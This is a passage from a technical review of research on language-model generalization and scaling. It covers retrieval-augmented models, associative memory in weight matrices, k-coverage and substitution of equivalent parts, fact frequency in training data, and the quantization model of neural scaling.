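If retrieval mostly supplies facts, it should help less on questions that require several steps. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested this by adding nearest-neighbour memories to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One memory held Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and the other mathematics textbooks. Each reduced perplexity on its own kind of text. Accuracy often improved on simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, but mostly by less than three percentage points. On reasoning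 tasks, it usually stayed about the same or fell. With the Wikipedia memory, for instance, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 14.8% to 12.1%.

The errors show that a similar context can lead to the wrong answer. The plain model correctly answered Tesco when asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, but the combined model answered Asda because the memory contained the phrase "Supermarket giant Asda" in a very similar context. Another question asked for an actor who had appeared in two television series, and the neighbours matched only one of the series. A third asked for the total of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The neighbours supplied numbers from unrelated passages, and the combined model answered 10 instead of 11.

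When Geng and colleagues made sure that the right answer was among the neighbours, accuracy rose from 25% to 50% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, and from 24% to 46% on Natural Questions. Better retrieval would clearly help, but about half of the answers were still wrong. Natural Questions mostly asks for single facts, so multi-step reasoning can't explain all the failures there. Part of the problem is the method, which adds up the neighbours' votes for the next word without letting the model read the retrieved passages.

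Later systems put the retrieved passages in the prompt. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built MassiveDS, a searchable collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, used a smaller and more carefully filtered collection of 380 billion words. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, retrieved from standard open training sets. Some of their results, in per cent:

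| Source and model | Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, Llama-2 7B | TriviaQA | 64.1 | 77.0 |
| | Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 |
| | MMLU | 45.8 | 49.3 |
| | MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Lyu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU Pro (harder exams) | 39.8 | 53.1 |
| | MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 55.9 |
| Fang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 1.5 | 74.0 |
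| | MMLU | 71.6 | 77.7 |
| | MATH-500 | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| | GPQA (graduate science) | 30.6 | 34.8 |

Retrieval helps by far the most on obscure facts, but its gains on mathematics and science are also substantial. Some of the earlier failures on reasoning tasks seem to come from narrow collections. In Lyu's experiments, retrieving only from an older copy of Wikipedia left accuracy on MATH almost unchanged at 46.1%, while retrieving from a collection of mathematical text raised it to 52.7%.

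A gain on MATH doesn't show whether the model reasoned or only looked up an answer. Some test questions are in the collections, but a worked solution to a similar problem can also help a model reason. Fang's group found 32% of MATH-500 and 14% of MMLU in common open training sets. Removing documents that overlapped with the questions reduced the gain on MATH-500, though a substantial gain remained, and made little difference on MMLU.

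Fang and colleagues also trained their own models and let each one retrieve from its training data. On MMLU, they estimated how much more training computation a model would need to do equally well without retrieval. The factor was 5.3 for the smallest amount of training computation, 7.2 for the next, and 2.9 for the largest. Perhaps larger models have already absorbed more of what retrieval supplies. The average factor was 6.2 for science and mathematics subjects and 2.5 for the humanities, though one would expect the reverse if retrieval only supplied facts. The researchers suggest that scientific and mathematical knowledge may be harder to absorb in training, or that the longer prompt lets the model do extra processing.

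In these experiments, the amount of available text and the quality of the match often change together. *ReasonIR* (2025) comes closer to isolating the quality of the match by using a search model trained to find passages that help with reasoning. When retrieving from a filtered version of MassiveDS, this model added 3.9 points on MMLU and 7.1 on GPQA compared with no retrieval, more than the best previous search model did.

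Shao's results on weaker models are the most relevant to sharp rises in accuracy. The Pythia models (up to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens) improved considerably on trivia when they could retrieve text, but stayed near chance on MMLU and MedQA even with MassiveDS. OLMo models, trained on more and better text, improved on both MMLU and MedQA. Missing facts are therefore unlikely to be the only reason weak models score at chance on MMLU. The models may also be unable to use a relevant passage or handle the multiple-choice format. The shortage of suitable textbooks in MassiveDS may have contributed too, although the OLMo models gained from the same collection.

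### The weights as a memory

*The AI Hippocampus* (2026) summarizes work suggesting that transformers store associations in their weight matrices, as sums of products of the vectors that represent tokens. Matching in an ordinary model, which has no list of stored sentences to search, would then happen when the network multiplies an input vector by such a matrix.

Giorlandino's group analysed the simplest version, in which a memory must link p inputs, such as cities, to p outputs, such as countries. Each input x has a random vector e_x and each output y has a random vector u_y, both of length d. A single matrix W with d² weights gives each output the score u_y · W e_x, and the memory returns the highest-scoring output. This models the match margin directly, since the right output must score higher than the best of the p − 1 others.

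The simplest way to fill the matrix is the Hebbian rule, which adds one product u e^T for each pair. If the competitors' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the right score averages d/√p and also has a standard deviation of 1. The strongest competitor scores about √(2 ln p). The average margin is therefore roughly

m ≈ d/√p − √(2 ln p)

with a spread of about 1. For 10,000 associations, the strongest competitor scores about 4.3. With d = 360 the average margin is −0.7, and Φ gives an accuracy of about 25%. With d = 510 the margin is 0.8 and the accuracy about 79%. The second matrix has only twice as many weights as the first. The approximation for the strongest competitor is rough at this size, but the example shows that a smoothly growing margin can produce a steep rise in accuracy when there are many competitors and little spread.

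Training does better than the Hebbian rule because it raises the right scores to just above the strongest competitor and keeps them close together, while the Hebbian rule leaves some far too high and others too low. For very large memories, Giorlandino and colleagues calculated that perfect recall is possible as long as p ln p is less than d²/2 with training, or d²/8 with the Hebbian rule. With a million weights (d = 1,000), the limits are about 46,500 associations for training and 13,200 for the Hebbian rule. Memories of realistic size store somewhat more. Beyond the limit, errors appear, but accuracy doesn't drop to zero.

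The number of associations this model can store grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports the same pattern in small trained networks, where the number of stored facts rose in proportion to the number of parameters. A set of facts counted as stored when accuracy reached 99%.

The results of Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* only appear to contradict this. They trained one-layer transformers on 45 to 49,920 random facts and looked for the narrowest network that could learn them all. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the networks also learned the vectors for their tokens, and the table of vectors grew with the number of facts, so the logarithm describes only the width, not the total number of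 parameters. Adding layers also let the networks learn more facts, but the number of facts grew more slowly than the number of layers.

Softmax matching is similarly efficient. According to *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023), the number of patterns that such a memory can distinguish grows exponentially with a power of the vectors' length. This may be because the advantage needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of competitors, as in the example with 1,000 competitors. However, the memory has to compare each query with every stored pattern.

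More parameters can thus improve matches by giving the right association a larger lead over the others. But these results are for random pairs, and each test repeats an input from training. A real test question usually only resembles what the model has stored, and a larger memory helps only if the model still retrieves the right entry. Khandelwal's memorizing network had stored its entire training set, but its perplexity on new text was 28.59, worse than the 17.96 of the same network trained normally.

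## Substituting equivalent parts and the limits of coverage

Similarity to a stored example doesn't reliably lead to the right answer, as when a model answered the supermarket question with Asda instead of Tesco. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) study a stricter rule, under which a learner may swap one part of an input for another if training has shown that the two parts behave alike. They reserve the term "pattern matching" for generalization that relies only on such swaps.

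The inputs that swaps can reach depend only on the training data, so they can be listed before any model is trained. If that list grows suddenly as the amount of data increases, accuracy could rise suddenly too.

### When two parts are interchangeable

Suppose that every input has three tokens. The first two describe a city and the third asks for something connected with it. The learner knows nothing about these words except six training examples:

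| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| capital, France, river | Seine |
| home, Louvre, river | Seine |
| capital, France, airport | Orly |
| home, Louvre, airport | Orly |
| capital, France, saint | Genevieve |
| seat, UNESCO, tower | Eiffel |

The pairs "capital, France" and "home, Louvre" both occur with "river" and with "airport", and their answers agree each time. Chang and colleagues call such parts functionally equivalent. For a chosen evidence count k, the definition has two conditions:

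- The training examples contain at least k contexts (settings of the remaining tokens) in which both parts occur.
- The two parts lead to the same answer in every context they share.

Here the equivalence holds for k = 1 and k = 2, but not for k = 3.

The substitution graph has a point for every possible input. A line joins two inputs if swapping functionally equivalent parts turns one into the other. The k-coverage of a training set consists of all inputs reachable from a training example by following any number of these lines.

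The unseen input "home, Louvre, saint" is covered at k = 2. Replacing "home, Louvre" with "capital, France" gives "capital, France, saint", which is in the training set, so the answer is Genevieve. The input "seat, UNESCO, saint" has the same answer, because UNESCO also has its seat in Paris, but it is not covered even at k = 1. The pair "seat, UNESCO" occurs only with "tower", and neither of the other two pairs occurs with "tower", so nothing in the six examples connects "seat, UNESCO" to them.

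Researchers who split such data at random would normally count both inputs as in-domain, because the training set contains the pair "seat, UNESCO" and a question about the patron saint of Paris. Coverage is narrower, because an input is covered only if the learner could also have found out that the two belong together.

If the learner sees one more training example, "seat, UNESCO, river" with the answer Seine, then four other unseen inputs become covered at k = 1. These are the UNESCO pair with "airport" and with "saint", and each of the other two pairs with "tower".

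But a single shared context is weak evidence that two parts are equivalent. "Capital, England" and "capital, France" both give Europe when the third token is "continent". If that were the only context they shared, k = 1 would allow the swap, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the Seine runs through London. A higher k makes such errors less likely but requires more data.

### Experiments with random two-step tasks

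Ordinary text offers many clues besides swaps, so Chang and colleagues built tasks without them. In the main one, the answer to an input (x₁, x₂, x₃) is

f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The function f₁ maps the first two tokens, x₁ and x₂, to an intermediate result b, and f₂ maps b and x₃ to the answer. With 50 possible tokens, each function is a table of 2,500 entries, which the researchers filled at random. The training examples include the three input tokens and the answer, but not b.

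The researchers allowed only 70% of the entries in each table to appear in training. That left about 61,000 usable combinations, from which they drew the training set. Their standard model, which followed the design of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, had 8 layers and 96 million parameters and started from random values. They used two test sets, one with 2,000 new combinations of entries that had appeared in training and one with 2,000 inputs that each needed at least one entry that had not.

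With 10,000 training examples, they sorted the new combinations by the highest k at which each was still covered. Accuracy rose with k. Inputs with strong evidence (high k) reached high accuracy early, while those with weak evidence still lagged after 50,000 passes through the training set. On inputs that needed an entry the model had not seen in training, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the chance rate for 50 tokens, however long training went on.

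That last result was certain in advance, since no learner can guess a random table entry it has never seen. The differences among covered inputs are more informative, but they could also come from how often each pair appears in training. Each usable opening pair appears about six times in 10,000 examples, though some appear more often by chance. Those pairs tend to share more contexts with others, and the model also trains on them more. Sorting by k doesn't separate these two effects.

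Measurements of the model's internal representations support the account more directly. If the model treats two opening pairs as interchangeable, it should represent them similarly. Chang and colleagues took the average similarity between pairs with the same intermediate result and subtracted the average for pairs with different ones. At the layer and position where they report the clearest grouping, the difference was 0.28 for inputs with k below 3, 0.43 for k = 3 and 0.50 for higher k. It was zero for uncovered inputs. When they replaced the representation of one opening pair with that of a pair leading to a different result, the model's answer tended to change accordingly, so the model uses these groups.

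The researchers then varied the size of the training set while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Near 20,000 examples, accuracy on new combinations rose sharply from failure to complete success. The answer is a single token, so the rise can't have come from the penalty that exact match imposes on long answers.

The result has two limitations. The 20,000 examples are about a third of all usable combinations, a far larger share than any real text could contain for most kinds of question. The researchers also stopped training 100 passes after the model had learned its training examples, and they acknowledge that a smaller set might be enough with much longer training.

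### Why coverage can arrive suddenly

The design lets us estimate how quickly evidence builds up. Each intermediate result has an average of 35 usable opening pairs that lead to it, and 35 usable third tokens that can follow. If the training set contains a share p of all usable combinations, two opening pairs with the same result both appear with a given usable third token with probability p². Doubling the data therefore quadruples the number of third tokens that the two pairs share.

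The next table follows one opening pair and its 34 partners, the other usable pairs with the same intermediate result. The figures are averages calculated from the design, not measurements:

| Training examples | Contexts shared with each partner | Partners sharing at least 1 | Partners sharing at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.23 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 21 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 33 | 25 |

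With 5,000 examples, links based on one shared context are already common, and Chang and colleagues found that every new combination in their test set was covered at k = 1. The model still failed with that many examples, so one shared context is evidently not enough in practice. If the model needs about three, it could go from failing to succeeding over a narrow range of dataset sizes. In the last column, four times as much data takes an opening pair from almost no well-supported partners to 25 out of 34.

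The same reasoning shows how much data a larger task needs. Suppose there are n tokens and N training examples. We can ignore the 70% limit because it doesn't affect the growth rate.

1. There are n³ possible inputs, so each is in the training set with probability of about p = N/n³.
2. Two opening pairs with the same intermediate result share about np² contexts. The chance that they share at least k is about (np²)^k / k!, as long as np² is small.
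3. Each opening pair has about n partners, and so about n(np²)^k / k! links to them.
4. Random graphs of this kind become connected when the average number of links passes roughly ln n. Below that, some pairs have no link at all. Above it, chains of swaps join practically every pair to every other.
5. Setting the number of links equal to ln n and solving for N gives N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) × (k! ln n)^(1/(2k)).

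Chang and colleagues prove this result for an idealized learner that answers correctly wherever k-coverage reaches. For large n, this learner almost certainly succeeds on all in-domain inputs once N is on the order of n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that, for k of 2 or more, it almost certainly fails on some two-step tasks when N is smaller. This second proof assumes that different intermediate results rarely give the same answers, which prevents false swaps like the one between London and Paris.

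The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2 and 2.33 for k = 3, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. To measure it, the researchers used between 50 and 200 tokens and looked for the smallest training set that gave 99% accuracy on new combinations. The required data grew as n to the power 2.26, where n is the number of tokens, so four times as many tokens require about 23 times as many examples.

A measured exponent of 2.26 agrees with the theorem, but so would any value between 2 and 2.5, so this is a weak test. It also doesn't show which k the model needs, because logarithmic factors still affect the apparent exponent between 50 and 200 tokens. Over that range, the formula in step 5 would give an apparent exponent of about 2.30 for k = 2. For k = 1, the proven bound has a factor of ln n, where step 5 gives the square root of ln n, and the apparent exponent would be about 2.22. The measurement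 is also imprecise. For each number of tokens, the researchers checked only that a training set three quarters as large failed, which could shift the exponent by up to 0.2.

### More parameters, the same growth in data

The exponent for the two-step task hardly depended on the size of the model. Chang and colleagues repeated the measurement with three sizes, and on two longer tasks:

| Parameters | Two steps | Two parallel steps, then a joint one | Three steps |
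|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

Mamba, a model that processes text without attention, had an exponent of 2.00 on the two-step task, though the researchers could test it only up to 100 tokens. The only large change, the drop from 2.47 to 2.17 in the middle column, could be due to the coarse measurement.

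An unchanged exponent means the need for data grows equally fast for small and large models. A larger model could still need, say, half as many examples at every size. But increasing the parameters 22-fold gave no sign that a large model can make up for missing evidence.

Coverage can therefore explain only some of the published jumps. The GPT-3 models were all trained on the same amount of text, so coverage was about the same for the 6.7-billion-parameter model as for the 13-billion-parameter one. The jump in arithmetic between them must have another cause. The larger model may have used weaker evidence, or needed fewer passes to do so, but the results above don't particularly suggest this. Coverage is a more likely explanation where the larger models were also trained on more text, as in the Chinchilla results on MMLU.

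Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, are more optimistic about size. They found that increasing the data and the model size lets standard networks generalize to new combinations, but only if the training data sufficiently cover the space of tasks, a condition close to Chang's. Similarly, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that image models learn to handle new combinations of concepts when the training data are diverse, and that more data alone is not enough. Adding examples that repeat the same few contexts does little to increase coverage.

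### When one token matters twice

Swapping fails when part of the input affects the answer by two routes. Suppose a product and a country determine a local price, and the final bill depends on that price, the country and a discount code. Two combinations of product and country may have the same local price, but swapping them can change the bill because the countries may have different taxes. The swap is safe only if both combinations have the same country.

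Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. In their version, x₂ helps determine the intermediate result and also enters the second step directly. In a random table with 50 tokens, about 50 opening pairs lead to each intermediate result, but on average only one of them has any given x₂. The evidence that would otherwise connect all 50 pairs therefore connects only very small groups of them.

The standard model did not reach full accuracy on this task even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations in its training set. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better, and Mamba failed in a similar way. The standard model reached 96% after 36,000 passes, but it had learned many separate cases where one general step would have been enough. Its internal representations grouped opening pairs by intermediate result and x₂ together (a difference in similarity of 0.18), not by intermediate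 result alone (0.01).

Writing out intermediate steps, often called chain-of-thought, helps much more with the need for data than with the other problem. When the researchers trained models to write b before the answer, a long task became a series of single steps, and the need for data grew much more slowly. For three steps, the exponent fell from about 2.6 to 1.76. With chain-of-thought, tasks with two, three and five steps had nearly the same exponent.

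Under path ambiguity, writing out the steps raised accuracy but did not make it perfect, even with training conditions that were sufficient for the ordinary two-step task. Once b is written, the model no longer needs x₁ but still needs x₂, and it has to learn which earlier tokens it can ignore. Chang and colleagues suggest that the training examples give it too little evidence for this, and they found that its representations still depended partly on x₂. They think path ambiguity may also contribute to language models' difficulty with planning, where one action often affects several later steps, but they did not test this.

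### Tests closer to ordinary text and code

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on English sentences about 500 invented people and 20 relations. The training text stated every individual fact, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and included a sample of questions that combine facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model had to answer new questions of this kind without writing out any steps.

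For two-step questions, 20,000 training questions gave 99.9% accuracy. Longer questions needed far more, and the rise was sharp:

| Questions | Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 100,000 | 4.9% |
| Three steps | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| Four steps | 1,000,000 | 6.3% |
| Four steps | 2,000,000 | 100% |

To find out why long questions required so much training data, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of the four-step questions. The model still had to combine four facts, but 20,000 training questions were now enough. The large data requirement comes from the number of possible combinations of relations, as one would expect if the model needs evidence about many of them. Teaching the model shorter questions first reduced the data needed, but the amount still grew quickly with the number of steps.

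Chang and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of this growth. It fits only loosely, because the theorem covers only two-step tasks and Yao's models also read each fact separately. Accuracy also depends on training time. After 5,000 batches, the model with 400,000 three-step questions already answered everything correctly, while the model with 200,000 was at about 10%.

Whole procedures, like parts of an input, can be equivalent. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels. Sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter, for instance, gives the same result as applying the two operations in reverse order. The learner can treat a new sequence like a familiar one that has the same effect,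 whereas in Chang's experiments the task is fixed and the learner swaps parts of the data.

Models trained only on final results depended heavily on such equivalences. Their accuracy was 4% when no test sequence shared even a weak equivalence with a training sequence, and 70% when every test sequence did. On random one-to-one tables, where no two sequences have the same effect, their accuracy was zero at every sequence length from two to six. Models that also learned to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, including those on random tables. They did worse when an operation appeared in positions where it had been rare in training.

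The size of the effect depends on what counts as equivalent. For their main result, Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as related if they agreed on just 1% of inputs. When they required 95% agreement, accuracy on the test sequences classed as unrelated was 84%, because many partial equivalences no longer counted as relationships. Models therefore benefit from parts that behave alike only some of the time. Chang's definition excludes these parts, since a single disagreement in a shared context rules out a swap. On natural data, k-coverage could underestimate what a model can do by imperfect substitution.

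Pruthi and colleagues also trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, further to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy improved substantially when the extra training included other programs for the same function, and only minimally when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't just linking names to outputs. The programs differed in other ways too, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence explains the whole improvement.

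### What random tables leave out

Language, arithmetic and code are full of regularities, unlike a random table, where no entry helps to predict another. A model that has learned these regularities can generalize to inputs outside coverage. Chang and colleagues describe two ways of doing so.

Property-based generalization uses a fact about an operation that holds for all its inputs, such as that the operation is commutative or that it ignores one input. A learner that knows that addition is commutative can work out 8 + 3 from 3 + 8, even if it has never seen 8 as the first number. Shared-operator generalization reuses one operation in different places. A learner that has only ever used "the mother of" as the first step of a question could apply it as the second step. The random tasks ruled out shared-operator generalization because f₁ and f₂ were unrelated tables.

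Some known failures of language models look like pattern matching without these additions. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". The reversed sentences lie outside coverage because the forward ones provide no shared contexts from which to infer them. A learner that could use the fact that the relation is reversible would answer these questions easily.

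When a model succeeds outside coverage, Chang and colleagues conclude that it used some other mechanism. This keeps the definition precise, but success on an ordinary benchmark then can't refute the account. Its firm predictions are limited to tasks that can be solved only by swapping equivalent parts. Nobody has computed the coverage of a real training text. The definition applies to inputs of a fixed length, and real text is also distributed much less evenly than the researchers' samples, with little evidence for many rare combinations.

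Reuse of an operation is easier to test. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained models on 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions that used only 95% of them. The test questions combined the remaining facts, which the models had seen only individually. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never got above zero accuracy on these questions. A four-layer transformer that passes each input through its layers twice learned to answer them after very long training.

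The researchers looked inside both models to find out why. Given "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", a transformer identifies John Lennon in its lower layers and has to look up his spouse in its higher ones. For the untested facts, the ordinary model found the intermediate answer but failed at the second step, because training had never required it to store those facts in the higher layers. When a model runs the same layers twice, a fact stored once is available for either step.

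An ordinary transformer can overcome this limit if its training data are arranged differently. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) used a similar task and an eight-layer model that did not reuse layers. They repeated every fact in a second format, with a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position it would have as the second step of a question. The model then learned to combine facts it had never seen combined with any others. It failed if only the held-out facts appeared in the new format, or if the training data contained no two-step questions. When they repeated only some of the held-out facts in the new format, the model answered some of the test questions correctly in a small version of the task but failed in a larger one.

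## How often a concept appears and how much a model can store

Nobody has computed k-coverage for a real training text, but researchers can count what the text contains. Concept coverage means which facts, ideas and methods appear in the training text, and how often. For example, a text of two trillion tokens may mention France and Paris together very often, but a particular star and its constellation perhaps 20 times.

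A larger training set mentions most concepts more often, and a model with more parameters may need fewer mentions to learn them. Only the effect of parameters could apply across the GPT-3 models, because OpenAI trained them all on the same amount of text.

### Counting facts in the training text

Researchers usually estimate how often a fact appears in a body of text by counting the documents or passages that contain both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris". Some of these don't state the fact, but the count is a fairly good approximation.

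Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models are more accurate on test items whose terms are common in the training text, and Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models often get rare facts wrong.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Because the model's training text is public, they could count the documents that mention each fact's subject and object together. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the probability that the model recalled a fact had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but had reached 0.95 by 125 billion.

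Individual facts are less predictable than a correlation of 0.93 suggests. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a probability of recall has to be averaged over facts of similar frequency, which hides much of the variation. The researchers also tried to predict individual answers by choosing a frequency cut-off for each language and expecting the model to recall every fact above it. These predictions were right for 60% of the facts in Spanish, 84% in Greek, and 82% in English, where the cut-off was 108 documents. But the model recalls about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would be right nearly as often.

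The model also recalled many facts that were rare in the language of the question, including 384 in Catalan that were below the cut-off. The researchers attribute most such cases to English text that states the same fact more often. This transfer worked mainly for certain relations involving names, which often look alike in both languages.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how the frequency of concepts in training data affects a model's internal representations. For each of 24 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays, they used eight examples to fit one linear map from the model's representation of the subject (Miles Davis) to its representation of the answer (trumpet). They then used the map to change the subject's representation, aiming to make the model give a different answer, such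 as "guitar", and counted how often it did.

This success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together. It stayed above 90% once that average passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, the thresholds held at every stage tested, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, so they probably don't just reflect the models' general improvement during training.

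The larger OLMo model apparently needs about a quarter as many mentions as the smaller one, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Recall doesn't always depend on such a map. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the map worked only 44% of the time and each star had appeared with its constellation only about 21 times.

Thresholds like these could make accuracy rise sharply on a test whose facts are all similarly common. If the training text grew tenfold with the same mix of topics, facts mentioned 300 times would be mentioned 3,000 times, and they would all pass OLMo-7B's threshold at about the same time. On a test that mixes common and rare facts, accuracy would rise gradually as one group after another passed the threshold. The steady relationship between recall and log frequency in the multilingual study looks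 like the second case.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use frequency to explain how smooth loss curves and sudden new skills can occur together. Their theory makes three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given one or not.
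2. Models learn the most useful ones first, and greater scale lets them learn more.
3. Frequencies of use follow a power law. The k-th most used skill is needed for a share p_k of predictions, where p_k is proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

In the simplest version, every prediction needs exactly one skill. Its loss is b before the model has learned that skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

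L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a skill the model lacks. It is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, so the loss above its floor, a, follows a power law.

If every skill takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for n = N/c skills, and the loss above the floor falls as 1/N^α. If learning a skill takes τ examples, a text with D examples contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, and the last skill learned is the one for which D × p_k equals τ. So n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as 1/D^(α/(α+1)).

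The numbers are easiest to follow with α = 1 and b − a = 2, which are illustrative values:

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Loss above the floor | Drop in loss from the last skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.116 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.012 | 0.0001 |

Learning the hundredth skill lowers the average loss by only about 0.0001, but it takes the model from failing to succeeding on a test that requires only that skill. As with facts, a test that mixes common and rare skills would show gradual improvement.

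Michaud's group built an artificial task to check that this can happen in a real network. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network must determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits contain an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Wider networks and networks trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order from most to least frequent. Networks began to solve each subtask at a fairly definite scale, while the average loss fell smoothly.

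In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematics for a simplified learner on the same kind of task. In their model, each skill follows an S-shaped curve over training time, and more frequent skills rise sooner. After they calibrated the model on the first skill alone, it predicted when the next four would appear in a two-layer network.

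### Evidence from language models

Both experiments used tasks designed to consist of separate skills. Michaud's group looked for such skills in ordinary text by measuring the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting their token tables.

The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but more often it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain the more common pattern if those predictions depend on several skills, but gradual learning would also produce it. The losses also didn't form two clear groups, as they would if every prediction depended on one skill that was either present or absent. Some of the abrupt drops could be noise, since there was only one training run per size.

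The researchers also tried to identify the skills. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they calculated the gradient, which describes how the loss on that token would respond to small changes in the parameters. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model predicts them in a similar way. Many groups made sense, such as one consisting of numbers that continued a sequence.

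The Pythia models' loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that the size of the k-th largest group is proportional to 1/k^1.083. The measured exponent for group sizes was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. The theory applies to the loss above the floor, while the 0.083 appears to come from fitting the whole loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that leaving out the floor can make a fitted exponent less than half its proper value. Besiroglu's fit, which includes a floor, gave about 0.35 for a different series of models. That would predict a group exponent of 1.35, also compatible with the measured 1.24.

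Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers can identify the quanta only after training, that many of them don't correspond to recognisable skills, and that the theory usually treats them as independent.

The order and timing of learning also depend on more than frequency. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, because the network began to improve rapidly on it after it had finished learning the common one. In a simplified model of how the two tasks compete, the delay depended strongly on the training algorithm, and with plain gradient descent the learning time grew roughly in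 proportion to rarity.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, therefore rank each skill by its frequency divided by how difficult it is given what the network has already learned. Computing x^8, for instance, becomes easier once a network can square numbers. In one experiment, the loss on each of 64 parity tasks dropped sharply, but at different times. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. They have not yet tested the theory on natural language.

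Other researchers have built on the quantization model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends it to argue that an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should gain more from scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a joint formula for model size and the amount of unique text. The formula uses unique text because repeating the same text adds no new rare skills.

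### Other explanations of the smooth curve

The loss can follow a power law even when the frequency of skills does not. Barkeshli's group trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Neither the network nor the walks had power-law structure, and the most common points were only slightly more common than the rest. The loss still followed a power law in the number of parameters (exponent 1.03) and in the amount of data (0.75).

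A second explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. When the network represented only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how frequent the others were, much as in the quantization model. When it represented all of them with overlaps, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of frequency patterns. This is because the average squared overlap between random directions is also inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

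The open language models they examined seem to be in the second situation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the fitted exponent for width as 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. It also notes that matching exponents don't show that overlaps cause the loss. To test that, researchers would have to change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

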